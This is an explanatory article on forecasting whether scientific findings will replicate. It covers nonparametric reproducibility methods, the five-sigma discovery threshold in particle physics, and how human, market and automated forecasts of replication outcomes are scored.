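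#### Equally likely gaps

A version by Frank Coolen and colleagues at Durham University uses an assumption by the statistician Bruce Hill instead of assuming a bell curve or any other shape. If 10 patients' responses are lined up in order, there are 11 gaps, counting the open-ended ones below the lowest and above the highest. Hill's assumption is that the next patient's response is equally likely to fall in any gap, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of being higher than all the others.

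Because the assumption does not specify where in a gap the new patient falls, it often gives a range of probabilities. Coolen and Bin-Himd calculated such ranges in *Reproducibility of some basic nonparametric tests* (2013) for a test that only counts how many patients improve. If 15 of 20 patients improve, the chance of at least 15 improving in a repeat is between 50% and 64%, a range that includes both earlier answers for these data, 54% and 61%. If 17 improve, the chance of at least 15 improving in a repeat is between 78% and 88%. But the range can be too wide to help. In a test that ranks the responses of six patients, the strongest possible result has a repeat probability between 50% and 100%.

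The program has to go through every way of ordering the old and new patients together to find the range. There are 924 orderings for 6 old and 6 new patients, but about 155 million for 15 and 15. *Nonparametric predictive inference for test reproducibility by sampling future data orderings* (Coolen and Marques, 2020) therefore uses a random sample of orderings. Coolen and Bin Himd (2020) turn the method into a bootstrap. The program picks a gap at random, draws a value from inside it, adds the value to the data and repeats. The bootstrap produces one probability instead of a range, but needs extra assumptions about where values fall inside a gap and how far the outer gaps extend.

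With very few patients, the parametric and nonparametric versions can give different results. In one of Aldawsari and colleagues' simulated samples, five measurements gave a test statistic of 1.551, just above the threshold of 1.533. The parametric version gave a 59% chance of another rejection, and the nonparametric version gave 44%. The t-test calculation with the reference prior gives about 50%. The parametric figure is probably too high because the method typically fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood, which underestimates the spread in small samples. With five measurements, it gives a standard deviation 11% below the usual estimate.

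#### Choosing a drug dose

The nonparametric bootstrap is most useful when a decision depends on several tests. *Statistical reproducibility for pairwise t-tests in pharmaceutical research* (Simkus, Coolen and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a preclinical experiment with a control group, A, and five increasing doses of a drug, B to F. Each group had 8 to 10 measurements. The researchers compared each group with the next and chose E, the lowest dose that the next dose did not significantly improve on.

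| Comparison | One-sided p-value | Chance of the same outcome again |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0003 | 94% |
| B and C | Below 0.0001 | 100% |
| C and D | 0.0007 | 88% |
| D and E | 0.019 | 59% |
| E and F | 0.60 (not significant) | 91% |

The reference-prior calculation for D and E gives about 63%, so dropping the bell curve costs the forecast a few points.

The chance of choosing dose E again was only 40%. In 36% of the simulated experiments, the same rule would have chosen D. Multiplying the five probabilities in the table gives 44%, which is too high partly because neighbouring comparisons share a group. If the new measurements for dose D are low, D looks better compared with C, but E has more trouble beating D. The simulation reproduces this link automatically. The 44% is also too high because the researchers adjusted the p-values for running five tests at once, which made significance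 harder to reach.

Simkus and colleagues repeated the simulation of the final decision ten times and got forecasts from 37% to 42%, while their forecasts for single comparisons hardly changed between runs. The number of simulated experiments explains this difference better than the use of several comparisons, which is the explanation they give. Each forecast for a single comparison averaged 100 batches of 1,000 simulated experiments, while each forecast for the final decision used one batch. The formula for simulation error gives a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points for one batch, close to the spread they found, and about 0.15 percentage points for a hundred.

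#### What the data-only methods leave out

Simkus, Coolen-Maturi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reproducibility*, prefer the nonparametric approach to a Bayesian one because it assumes less about the data. It still assumes that old and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. They think this assumption could be reasonable when the same team repeats a study in the same laboratory by the same method, but call it arguable when the laboratory is different. They rule it out when the method changes.

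Making fewer assumptions about the shape of the data does not protect a forecast from the winner's curse. That may be acceptable for a laboratory that wants to know whether its own unselected result would hold up next month. But readers see a published finding partly because it was significant, so the lack of a prior matters much more in that case than the choice between a bell curve and equally likely gaps between observations.

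## The five-sigma rule in physics

Particle physicists guard against lucky results mainly with a threshold that luck alone almost never reaches, rather than with shrinkage. They claim a discovery only when z is at least 5, which they call five sigma, and they describe a result of at least 3 sigma as "evidence". *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) gives the p-value at 5 sigma as 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million. This p-value is one-sided because a new particle would normally add events to the data. At 3 sigma, the one-sided p-value is 0.00135, or about 1 in 740.

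Physicists usually test their data against the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. Suppose it predicts 100 collisions of a certain kind and a detector records 150. A random count that averages 100 has a standard deviation of about √100 = 10, so the excess of 50 is roughly 5 standard deviations, or 5 sigma.

### Where the rule came from

In the 1960s, physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms of mass. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the five-sigma rule to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Each year, chance alone would push about 135 of those past 3 sigma and about three past 4 sigma, enough to explain many claimed particles that nobody could confirm.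 A chance bump would pass 5 sigma only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma and told experimenters to treat anything weaker as a reason to repeat the experiment.

Judging bumps by eye made false discoveries more likely. The physicist Gerry Lynch wrote a program that hid a real histogram among a hundred simulated ones containing no particle. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

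A strict threshold also misses real particles. Suppose 50 of Rosenfeld's 100,000 bumps come from real particles, each with a true effect of 4 sigma:

| Threshold | Real particles found | False alarms | Share of claims that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 42 | 135 | 24% |
| 4 sigma | 25 | 3 | 89% |
| 5 sigma | 8 | 0.03 | 99.6% |

At 5 sigma nearly every claim is right, but physicists need more data before they can claim to have discovered 42 of the 50 particles. They can often wait for it, since an accelerator runs for years.

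The philosopher Kent Staley, in *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics*, draws on work by the historian Allan Franklin, who dates the convention's present form to the discovery of the top quark in the mid-1990s. The CDF collaboration at Fermilab first found a 2.8-sigma effect and deliberately called it "evidence". It published an "observation" only after more data had raised the effect above 5 sigma.

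### What five sigma predicts about a repeat

With a flat prior on the true effect and an exact repeat of the same size, the chance that the new result reaches a threshold of t sigma is Φ((z − t)/√2), where z is the original result in sigma and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Original result | Repeat has p ≤ 0.05 | Repeat reaches 3 sigma | Repeat reaches 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
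| 3 sigma | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4 sigma | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5 sigma | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A discovery that barely reaches 5 sigma has an even chance of falling short in a repeat with the same amount of data, though the effect will rarely disappear. With four times the data, the chance of reaching 5 sigma again rises to 99%.

Joe Incandela, then spokesperson of the CMS experiment at CERN, made a similar practical argument to Staley. A result can easily lose a sigma when more data arrive, which would leave a five-sigma finding solid but a four-sigma finding marginal. Under the flat prior, a repeat experiment of the same size comes out at least one sigma weaker 24% of the time.

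### Four reasons for such a high threshold

These forecasts depend on the flat prior and the stated uncertainty, and physicists have learned to distrust both. *Five sigma revisited* (Lyons, 2023) gives four reasons for the five-sigma rule: earlier effects that vanished, underestimated systematic errors, searches in many places, and the low plausibility of most new theories.

#### Effects that vanished

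Physicists remember many 3-sigma and 4-sigma effects that were not significant when repeated, although flat-prior forecasts give 3-sigma effects a 77% chance and 4-sigma effects a 93% chance of being significant again in a repeat of the same size.

The best-known example is a pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks rather than the three in a proton or neutron. Junk and Lyons recount that four experiments produced evidence for one in 2003, at 4 to 5 sigma, and that six more supported it over the next couple of years. Larger data sets then showed no sign of it. One team repeated its experiment with the same reaction and beam energy but many more events, and failed to confirm its earlier result. Physicists concluded that this particle does not exist.

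This history supports caution, but not a threshold of exactly 5 sigma. Staley mentions another pentaquark claim that reached 6.2 sigma and was also wrong, and Franklin found an erroneous result at 20 sigma. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, suggests checking whether claims at 5 sigma have been false less often than claims at 4 sigma.

#### Underestimated errors

Physicists include an allowance for systematic errors, which more data would not remove, in the total uncertainty, but the allowance is partly a judgement.

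If the true uncertainty is twice the stated one, a 5-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma result, like the blood pressure finding. The chance of significance in an equally precise repeat drops from 0.98 to 0.65, and the one-sided p-value rises from 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.006, a factor of about 20,000. (If the repeat shares the original's systematic error, the two may agree anyway.)

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo gives a more detailed example on the website Science 2.0. A team expects 3 background events, with a systematic uncertainty of 20%, and observes 17. The p-value is 0.00000025, just past 5 sigma. But the 20% was a guess about how well theorists understood the background, and if the right figure were 200%, the p-value would be 0.025. Dorigo loosely based the example on a mistaken 1984 claim to have found the top quark, made when simulations of the background were too crude.

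Lyons describes a useful check suggested by the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to calculate how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to reduce a result to 5 sigma, and then judge whether errors that large are believable. A 7-sigma result would fall to 5 sigma if the total uncertainty were 40% larger.

#### Searching in many places

An archaeologist noticed that a line through two of the stones at Stonehenge pointed to an ancient monument in France, and calculated that this was very unlikely to happen by chance. But Lyons explains that the chance that *some* pair of stones points to *some* ancient monument in the world is above 50%. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. In a particle search, the local p-value is the chance that random fluctuations would produce a bump at least as strong as the one observed at the same mass, and the global p-value is the chance that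 they would produce one anywhere in the search.

The global p-value divided by the local one is the trial factor. For a search over a range of masses it is approximately

trial factor ≈ 1 + N × √(π/2) × z,

where z is the local significance and N is the number of effectively independent positions in the range. The factor grows with z because the physicists also choose the exact position at which the bump looks strongest, which matters more for large bumps.

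Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells devised the standard way to find N. They simulate about 100 data sets with no particle in them and count how often the test statistic rises past a low level as the mass changes. They then use a known formula to extend that count to high levels, so they don't have to simulate about ten million data sets to see 5-sigma flukes directly. In their example, where N is 5.58, a local 3-sigma bump has a trial factor of about 22 and a global significance of 1.9 sigma, while a local 5-sigma bump has a trial factor of about 36 and a global significance of 4.3 sigma.

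Physicists have to choose the range. A graduate student may count only their own histogram, while the head of CERN might count every analysis in the laboratory. ATLAS and CMS, the two experiments that found the Higgs boson, each reported the global significance for a wide and a narrow range of masses. Staley notes that the wide range at ATLAS was 14 times the size of the wide range at CMS.

A replication largely avoids the look-elsewhere effect because the second team tests only the mass reported in the first study, so its p-value needs no correction for searching many masses. But the original local z is still inflated, and a forecaster who puts it into the flat-prior formula will be too optimistic.

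#### Implausible claims

A surprising claim needs stronger evidence than an expected one. The largest possible Bayes factor is 90 at 3 sigma and about 268,000 at 5 sigma. The table shows the highest possible probability of a new effect after each result.

| Probability beforehand | After 3 sigma | After 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99.96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 96% |
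| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 21% |

Five sigma is more evidence than physicists need to accept an effect they already expect, but not enough to accept one that would overturn a principle they have tested for a century.

### How six famous results turned out

| Result | Reported significance | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson, 2012 | 5.9 and 5.0 sigma | Confirmed | A real particle |
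| 750 GeV excess, 2015 | 3.9 and 3.4 sigma | Gone in 2016 | Chance |
| Faster-than-light neutrinos, 2011 | About 6 sigma | Corrected in 2012 | Method |
| R(K) anomaly, 2021 | 3.1 sigma | Gone in 2022 | Method |
| CDF's W boson mass, 2022 | 7 sigma | Contradicted by other experiments | Probably method |
| Muon's magnetic moment | About 4 sigma in 2023 | Gap narrowed as the prediction changed | Mainly theory |

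**The Higgs boson.** ATLAS detected the Higgs boson with a local significance of 5.9 sigma. Because it had searched masses from 110 to 600 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV), the trial factor was about 100, which reduced the global significance to 5.1 sigma. The particle is now so well established that physicists measure its properties in detail. The CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* gives a mass of 125.065 ± 0.088 GeV. Brigham (2026), in *Most comprehensive study yet of the Higgs boson at CMS*, reports that the experiment's largest combined study of the particle found no significant deviation from theory.

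ATLAS and CMS both saw more photon pairs than expected at 750 GeV, and *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) lists the significances. For 3.9 sigma, the flat-prior formula gives a 91% chance that a repeat of the same size will be significant, but the larger 2016 samples showed no excess. A fluctuation is the natural explanation, because the experiments had searched many masses and many kinds of event, which the formula doesn't take into account.

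In the OPERA experiment in Italy, neutrinos sent from CERN seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds before light would have. *Discovery or fluke* (Lyons, 2012) explains that most physicists suspected an overlooked experimental fault from the start because the prior probability of faster-than-light neutrinos was tiny. The team later found a loose fibre-optic cable in its timing system, a fault that measuring more neutrinos would not have revealed.

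The ratio R(K) compares how often a B meson, a particle containing a bottom quark, decays to muons with how often it decays to electrons. The Standard Model predicts nearly equal rates, but CERN's LHCb experiment had found fewer decays to muons. LHCb's December 2022 result was much closer to the prediction. Lyons attributes the earlier anomaly to a source of background that the analysis had missed.

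CDF measured the W boson's mass as 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, and *Radiative corrections to the S, T, U parameters* (2025) compares this with a prediction of 80,353 ± 6 MeV. Dumé (2026), in *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions*, reports that CMS has since found 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV. If both experiments had stated their uncertainties correctly, CMS would have had about a 1 in 25 million chance of measuring a mass that far below CDF's, so chance is not a serious explanation for the difference.

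Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, leave CDF out and use an average of the other experiments, 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV. When all the measurements are adjusted to the same model of the proton, CDF's uncertainty is 16 MeV and its result differs from the others by almost 4 sigma. That larger uncertainty alone reduces the 7-sigma conflict with the prediction to about 4.6 sigma. Nobody has identified the error, and *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data might resolve the discrepancy.

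In 2023, the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, differed from the predicted value by about 4 sigma. The prediction depends on a contribution from quarks, which theorists can calculate from other experiments' data or by simulating the quarks on a computer. The simulations gave a value closer to the measurement. In 2025 the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, which compiles the standard prediction, adopted the simulations, and the gap was no longer significant. Fischer and colleagues note that the data used in the older, data-based method conflict with one another.

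Chance explains only one of the five anomalies. The two largest, at 6 and 7 sigma, easily passed the threshold. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often 5-sigma claims fail, but they show that the threshold doesn't prevent failures with causes other than chance.

### One threshold for every claim

Lyons would prefer to match the threshold to the claim. To start a discussion, the 2013 paper proposes thresholds that depend on how surprising and important the claim is, how many places the team searched and how much systematic errors matter. These thresholds assume the team has already made some correction for searching in many places.

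| Claim | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|
| Single top quarks, which theory already predicts | 3 sigma |
| Muon's magnetic moment differs from theory | 4 sigma |
| Higgs boson | 5 sigma |
| Supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner | 7 sigma |
| Neutrinos travel faster than light | Above 8 sigma |

Dorigo calls the 5-sigma rule an ill-founded convention. He says that most experienced experimenters were convinced of the Higgs boson six months before the announcement, without waiting for 5 sigma, because both experiments had matching signs of the particle above 3 sigma even after correcting for the look-elsewhere effect (the greater chance of a false signal when searching in many places).

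A fixed threshold also does not depend on what the new theory predicts. In an example from Lyons, the accepted theory predicts 1 event, a rival predicts 10, and the experiment records 10. This is a 5.2-sigma excess over the accepted theory's prediction, and the result is more than a million times as probable under the rival. With ten times the running time, the predictions become 10 and 100. If the experiment now records 31 events, the excess is 5.3 sigma, but the result is about 120 million times as probable under the accepted theory. In practice, 31 events would fit neither theory well, and physicists would look for a third explanation or a mistake.

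Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, doubts that experienced physicists apply the rule mechanically, but worries that many have forgotten its purpose. Some demand 5 sigma even after correcting for the number of places searched, although the rule was mainly meant to cover that. Cowan (2013), in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, thinks that after such a correction, chance is no longer the main worry at around 3 sigma. Grosso and colleagues still want 5 sigma after the correction, because nobody can count all the other searches going on in the field.

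The best argument for a single threshold, as Junk and Lyons point out, is that without one fixed in advance, credit for discoveries would go to the teams with the lowest standards. Thresholds that varied by search could meet that objection if physicists agreed on the threshold for each search before seeing its data.

### Anomalies below five sigma

Junk and Lyons present particle physics as a field that learned from its mistakes. They credit the 5 sigma threshold, long internal reviews and blind analysis, in which physicists fix their methods before they see the result. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, replies that this overlooks the anomalies that never reach 5 sigma. The 750 GeV excess inspired about 500 papers before it vanished, and similar but usually smaller episodes occur about once a year. No one had announced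 a discovery, so the official error rate was unaffected, but the field still lost time and credibility.

Fowlie partly blames p-values, which researchers read as stronger evidence than they are. If an effect is as likely as not beforehand, a p-value of 0.05 still leaves at least about a 30% chance that there is no effect. Junk and Lyons answered that experimenters mostly use p-values to control how often they make false claims. Fowlie then asked why, in that case, anyone responds to an anomaly below 5 sigma.

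That question is hard for physicists to answer because they call a 3 sigma result "evidence". The 500 papers support Fowlie's case less strongly, because a small chance of a revolutionary discovery can justify a lot of work. Fowlie accepts that whether physicists misjudge an anomaly's strength is separate from how much attention it deserves.

A replication forecast would help with the second question. Suppose a 3-sigma bump had a 1% chance of being real before it was observed, and that if it is real, its true size is the observed one. A repeat experiment of the same size then has about a 42% chance of producing a significant result, compared with 77% under the flat prior.

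### Would it work in medicine or psychology?

Junk and Lyons think 5 sigma makes more sense in particle physics than in medical trials. Muons don't differ in age or income the way patients do, so physicists don't have to check whether their sample is typical. Building an experiment accounts for most of its cost, so collecting more data is relatively cheap. And taking another three years to discover a law of nature doesn't change the law, whereas patients may die waiting for a drug.

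The blood pressure trial gives an idea of the price:

| Threshold | Patients for 80% power if the true reduction is 2.5 mmHg | Chance that 100 patients reveal a true reduction of 4 mmHg | Average estimate when they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.05 | 126 | 98% | 4.05 mmHg |
| p ≤ 0.005 | 214 | 88% | 4.22 mmHg |
| p ≤ 0.0001 | 359 | 54% | 4.73 mmHg |
| 5 sigma | 546 | 16% | 5.53 mmHg |

A trial needs more than four times as many patients at 5 sigma as at a threshold of 0.05. A stricter threshold without larger samples makes the winner's curse worse. If researchers using 5 sigma kept to 100 patients per trial, they would miss 84 of every 100 treatments that lower blood pressure by 4 mmHg and would exaggerate the effects of the other 16 by more than a third.

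The case for a stricter threshold is stronger in psychology than in medicine, because extra participants often cost little and delays seldom lead to deaths. But 5 sigma seems much stricter than reliable replication requires, since findings with p-values near 0.0001 have about an 80% chance of replicating in the social science collections. The right threshold depends more on the number of tests than on the discipline. A genetic study that tests a million variants needs a p-value threshold of 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each one to keep its overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, which is stricter than the physicists' rule.

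No threshold corrects a biased method. The flawed blood pressure trial, in which everyone took the placebo first, would almost never reach 5 sigma with 100 patients but would reach it 91% of the time with 1,000. A field that adopted the rule and enlarged its trials to meet it would make such errors more likely to pass.

Medicine might do better to split the same patients between two trials. If the treatment truly lowers blood pressure by 2.5 mmHg, one trial of 546 patients has an 80% chance of reaching 5 sigma, while two trials of 273 have a 97% chance of both being significant at 0.05. Two trials protect much less against chance, since a useless treatment would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts, compared with once in 3.5 million for one trial at 5 sigma. However, the second team can give half its patients the treatment first.

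## How forecasts compare with actual replications

The blood pressure treatment had a 32% chance of a significant result in a new hospital. We can't tell from one trial whether that was a good forecast, because a 32% chance is compatible with both success and failure. To judge a forecasting method, we need to compare many forecasts with the results of the corresponding replications.

### Scoring a forecast

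A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the findings they give a 30% chance of replicating do replicate, about 80% of those they give an 80% chance, and so on. Calibration alone is not very useful. If half of a field's findings replicate, someone who forecasts 50% for every finding is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a funder choose between papers.

The Brier score also rewards telling findings apart. If p is the forecast, and y is 1 for a finding that replicates and 0 for one that doesn't, then

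Brier score = average of (p − y)².

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Here is a forecaster with five findings:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Replicated | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | Replicated | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | Failed | 0.36 |
| 0.32 | Failed | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | Failed | 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.60, so the Brier score is 0.60 / 5 = 0.12.

A forecaster who gives every finding a 0.5 probability of replicating gets a Brier score of 0.25, because the squared error is 0.25 whether or not the finding replicates. This requires no knowledge of the findings, so a method that takes time or money should at least beat it. A forecaster can easily do worse. For example, always saying 0.9 gives a score of 0.41 if half the findings replicate.

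Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes a finding has a 32% chance of replicating can expect a score of 0.218 by saying 32%, compared with 0.266 by saying 10% to sound decisive. Some studies instead use the average absolute error, which forecasters can expect to lower by exaggerating. If a finding has a 60% chance of replicating, the expected absolute error is 0.48 for a forecast of 60% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%.

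Overconfidence can cancel out real knowledge. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 findings a 70% chance, and 30 of them replicate, and gives another 50 findings a 30% chance, and 20 of them replicate. The forecaster has some ability to sort findings but still scores 0.25. Saying 60% and 40% would have scored 0.24. Statisticians separate the two effects by writing

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

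Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the share of findings that replicate, and it is largest when r is one half. Resolution measures how much the replication rates in the forecaster's groups differ from the overall rate. In this example the three terms are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01.

Differences between Brier scores look small even when they matter. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who divides findings into two equal groups, one in which 72% replicate and one in which 28% do, scores 0.20.

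Some studies report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, so a forecaster whose probabilities are all far too high can still have a high AUC.

### The replications available for testing

Until recently, forecasters had a few fairly small projects to test their methods on.

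| Project | Original findings | Significant again in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 97 | 36% |
| Economics experiments, 2016 | 18 | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% |
| Preclinical cancer biology, 2021 | 97 | 43% |

In April 2026, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues published *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which reports a much larger set of replications, covering 274 claims from 164 papers. The work was part of SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find ways of judging research claims. The original papers appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from psychology and economics to education and sociology. The project drew papers at random from these journals, but could replicate only those for which it found a willing team and a feasible method.

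Of the 274 claims, 151 were significant again in the original direction (55.1%, 95% confidence interval 49% to 61%). The rate by paper was lower, at 49.3% (44% to 55%). A paper with two of its four claims replicated counts as half a success in this rate, so papers with many successful claims carry less weight. Rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

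For another 24 claims, the replication found a significant effect in the *opposite* direction. If every original effect had been zero, we would expect about seven such results (2.5% of 274), and an exact repeat of a correct finding would almost never produce one. Some of the original studies probably had the wrong sign by chance, and some effects may have reversed in a new setting.

The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. It kept about 40% of its size, whereas the shrinkage prior for the blood pressure trial kept two thirds. Tyner and colleagues reported an 82% loss in shared variance, which is a larger drop because shared variance is the square of the correlation. In replications that collected new data, the median fell from 0.28 to 0.11. In those that used existing data the original authors had not analysed, it fell only from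 0.13 to 0.10, as one would expect if the original estimates in those studies were less inflated.

The thirteen measures that gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% come from Tyner and colleagues. The median was 49.3%, and five of the measures show why the range is so wide:

| Measure of success | Papers that replicated |
|---|---|
| Original and new results are significant when pooled | 74.8% |
| New estimate is inside the prediction interval | 51% |
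| New result is significant in the same direction | 49.3% |
| New estimate is inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 39% |
| Original estimate is inside the new 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

Pooling is lenient because the original result is already significant. If a second blood pressure trial with 100 patients found a reduction of only 0.3 mmHg, the pooled result would still have p = 0.048. The last measure is strict because a large replication has a narrow confidence interval, which can easily miss a noisy original estimate. If the trial were repeated exactly with 400 patients, the new interval would contain the original 2.5 mmHg only 62% of the time, assuming a flat prior.

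A forecast of one measure of replication success should not be scored on another. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, makes this point about software that predicts replicability. Its developers trained it on the replication teams' own verdicts in the 2015 psychology project, where 39% of the studies counted as successes. If the original and new data had been pooled, 68% would have counted. The software might predict the verdicts well, but Lee objects to presenting its output as a measure of how much confidence a claim deserves, because the pooled evidence is more relevant to that.

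### Testing the p-value forecast

Vu and Faridani checked their forecast against 70 replications from the psychology, economics and social science projects. The forecast uses only the original study's p-value and the distribution of true effects in its field. They adjusted the forecasts for the replications' sample sizes. They also had prices for the same 70 studies from prediction markets, where researchers had bet on the outcomes beforehand.

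| Field | Brier score of the markets | Brier score of the p-value forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| All, with equal weight for each field | 0.220 | 0.216 |

The overall gap of 0.004 is far too small to support the abstract's claim that the p-value forecast outperformed prediction markets. If the two forecasts for a typical study differed by 20 percentage points, chance alone would move the gap by about 0.02 in a sample of 70, and a different outcome in one of the 18 economics experiments would have changed it by 0.007. The p-value forecast did better in economics and the markets did better in social science, with about twenty studies in each field, so which did better overall depends on how the fields are weighted.

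Surprisingly, reading one number from each paper worked about as well in this test as paying groups of experts to study the papers and trade. Both methods beat the 0.25 baseline.

In psychology, neither method beat it by much. A forecaster who knew in advance that 36% of the project's findings would replicate, and gave every finding that probability, would score about 0.23 if the tested studies replicated at the same rate.

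Vu and Faridani also tested calibration by fitting a straight line to the outcomes as a function of the forecasts. Perfect calibration would give a line with intercept 0 and slope 1. The p-value forecast was consistent with perfect calibration (p = 0.762), while the markets were somewhat too optimistic (p = 0.084). With 70 studies, this test would miss fairly large errors, and it pools the three fields, so results from the other two can mask an error in one. In the 2022 paper, Vu had used a closely related model to predict the share of findings that would replicate. The prediction was almost exactly right for economics (60% predicted, 61% observed) but much too high for psychology (54% predicted, 36% observed).

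The obvious next step is to test the forecast on the 2026 SCORE data. Vu and Faridani published their paper in August, four months after the SCORE results, but they validated the forecast only on the projects from 2015, 2016 and 2018. They would first have to estimate new curves, because their economics and social science curves come from laboratory and other experiments, whereas much of the SCORE collection consists of surveys and existing records. There is some reason to expect a worse result, since z-curve, the method that Replication Index tried on 222 findings, predicted far too many successes.

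### What experts predict

In a prediction market for replications, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 70 cents implies a 70% chance of replication, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on classic findings in social psychology and decision making. Each trader got $50 to bet over two weeks. The markets implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, and a survey of the same people beforehand gave 65%. Of the 28 findings, 16 (57%) replicated. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.43 for the markets and 0.26 for the survey, but with 28 studies the confidence interval for the markets runs from 0.07 to 0.69, and the survey's includes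 zero.

Prediction markets and surveys performed more similarly in earlier projects. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which forecasts correlated with replication outcomes at 0.58 for markets and 0.56 for surveys. Forecasters were too optimistic by 14 percentage points in markets and 12 in surveys. Surveys thus seem to predict replication almost as well as markets, without requiring a trading platform.

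The largest collection of human forecasts covers 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) compares two SCORE teams. Replication Markets used surveys and markets with prizes. repliCATS had small groups discuss each paper, then combined their individual estimates mathematically. Both teams reached an AUC of 0.76. Forecasts fell on the correct side of 50% for 73% of findings in Replication Markets and 68% in repliCATS.

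Only 37 of the 3,000 papers had a suitable replication to check against, so these results are much less precise than the project's size suggests. A 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.76 would be roughly 0.6 to 0.9, and the difference between 73% and 68% is two papers.

Experience in forecasting may matter little. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), which covered early papers on COVID-19, beginners and experienced forecasters both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them.

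### What machines predict

Three other SCORE teams built automated systems. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the spread of human experts' judgements modestly well but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The developers had trained them mainly to predict experts' judgements, because they had many of these and few replication outcomes. A system trained this way can copy the experts' general level of confidence without learning why one claim is stronger than another.

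In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let human researchers bet in the same market as trading programs trained on 402 past replications. They tested the markets on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were still unpublished, and concluded that mixed markets generally did as well as or better than markets with programs alone.

That conclusion rests on absolute errors. The Brier scores, calculated from the final prices in the paper, are 0.249 for the programs alone and 0.246 for the mixed markets. Neither is meaningfully better than always saying 0.5. The programs' prices all lay between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted success for every claim and were right about the 17 that replicated. Human-only markets, which covered 15 of the claims, scored 0.244. (The score would be 0.208 if one price of 0.23 is a slip for 0.77, which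 is plausible because the paper lists it as a prediction of success.)

#### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The best evidence on automated forecasts comes from a public competition, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams could use any automated method, including language models. They received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could also train on hundreds of earlier replication results. In the first round, they had to predict outcomes that were not yet public.

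| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate of the fifth of claims rated highest | 4 points above the lowest fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the fifth of claims rated lowest | | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, every team would have done better by submitting 0.5 for every claim. The organisers then released the outcomes for teams to train on. By the organisers' count, which uses each team's best model, every team beat that baseline in the second round. Teams could submit several models, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, a preprint about the competition, says that "nearly all" models beat it. Picking each team's best model after the outcomes are known slightly overstates the teams' performance.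 The median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, still below the human forecasters' 0.76, though the humans forecast different claims.

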